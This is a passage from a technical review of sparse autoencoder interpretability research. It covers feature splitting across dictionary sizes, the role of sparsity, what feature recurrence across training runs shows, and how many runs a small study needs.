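If large dictionaries keep most of the features found in small ones, broad features shouldn't disappear when they split. Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is a temporary effect of the dictionary being too small. For example, a dictionary with one feature to spare would learn a broad royalty feature. With two, it would learn one for royal men and one for royal women, and no feature would fire on both. With three, it could learn separate features for royalty, men and women.

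They found this pattern for inputs starting with "a". The table shows how often the general "a" feature fired on four kinds of input:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The broad feature lost most of its coverage and then regained it, but its direction changed much less. It pointed mainly along the same "a" direction at all three sizes. A comparison of directions would probably have counted it as the same feature each time, even at 2,048, where it did not activate on most words starting with "ab". Some of the 70% may therefore be features that kept their direction but lost much of their coverage.

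Sparsity seems to matter at least as much as dictionary size. Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, and the dip disappeared when they also used the higher k for the smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues kept L0 between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold, so training strongly favored merging concepts in their large SAEs. That could explain much of the disagreement. With an L1 penalty, a larger dictionary may not be enough to prevent merging, because combining "royal" and "queen" lowers the penalty at any dictionary size.

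Nobody has shown that the theory holds for small language models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a next step. A vector for a whole text probably contains more about the text's subject than the activation at one token, which depends heavily on the token itself. The models they tested also have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. A k of 128 is small compared with those numbers but is a quarter of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, which may be too dense for the theory's assumptions. Training dictionaries of 512 to 32,768 features on Pythia-70M at several L0s would test the theory on a small model with little compute.

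### What agreement is worth

A feature can recur without representing a concept that the model uses. A single-token feature for "king" returns easily, especially in an early layer, because the token appears in the text whatever the seed. Repeated training also can't reveal systematic errors that the training objective favours, such as absorption, so Smith's argument works only for random mistakes.

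Whether a feature recurs is still more informative than its automatic explanation score. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many features had high scores but very few recurred reliably. The tokens in the text were evidently not enough to produce a stable dictionary at the depth they tested.

A meaningful feature can also fail to recur because it is rare, like the one for Supreme Court citations, or because different runs split a group of related concepts differently. If one run has a feature for monarchs and another has separate features for kings and queens, neither is necessarily wrong.

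### How many runs a small study needs

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of how much of a dictionary recurs, because the estimate averages over thousands of features. They say little about any one feature. If a feature has a match in every other run, or in none, these are the recurrence rates that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

| Total runs | Match in every other run | Match in no other run |
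|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 5% | at most 95% |
| 3 | at least 22% | at most 78% |
| 5 | at least 47% | at most 53% |
| 10 | at least 72% | at most 28% |
| 96 | at least 97% | at most 3% |

Three to five runs are a sensible minimum for describing a dictionary, and about ten for claiming that a particular feature is stable. At the speed of Nanda's replication on GELU-1L, ten runs of a billion tokens each would take about 60 hours on one graphics card. If that is too long, statistics from a single run can help predict which features are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six such statistics ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

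The runs need to start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google had used the same seed for every GemmaScope SAE, which may have inflated an earlier estimate of how well features match between layers. It also helps to change the seed, the text and the dictionary size separately, because a feature may return after one change but not another.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three useful numbers for each pair of runs: the average similarity of each feature to its closest match, the share of features with a similarity above 0.7, and the share that also pass the stricter test on encoder weights. A small study should add results at a second threshold, such as 0.9, and give separate figures for single-token features and for live features. It should also state the SAE design, L0, dictionary size and number of training tokens,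 because each can change the result.

The most direct way to check whether a feature for a named concept returns is to repeat the original test on every run. A researcher looking for royalty could run the probes for "queen", "monarch" and "Stephen King" on all ten dictionaries and report how many contain a feature that passes. A royalty feature that returned with a somewhat different direction would still count, but one that kept its direction and no longer fired on "queen" would not.
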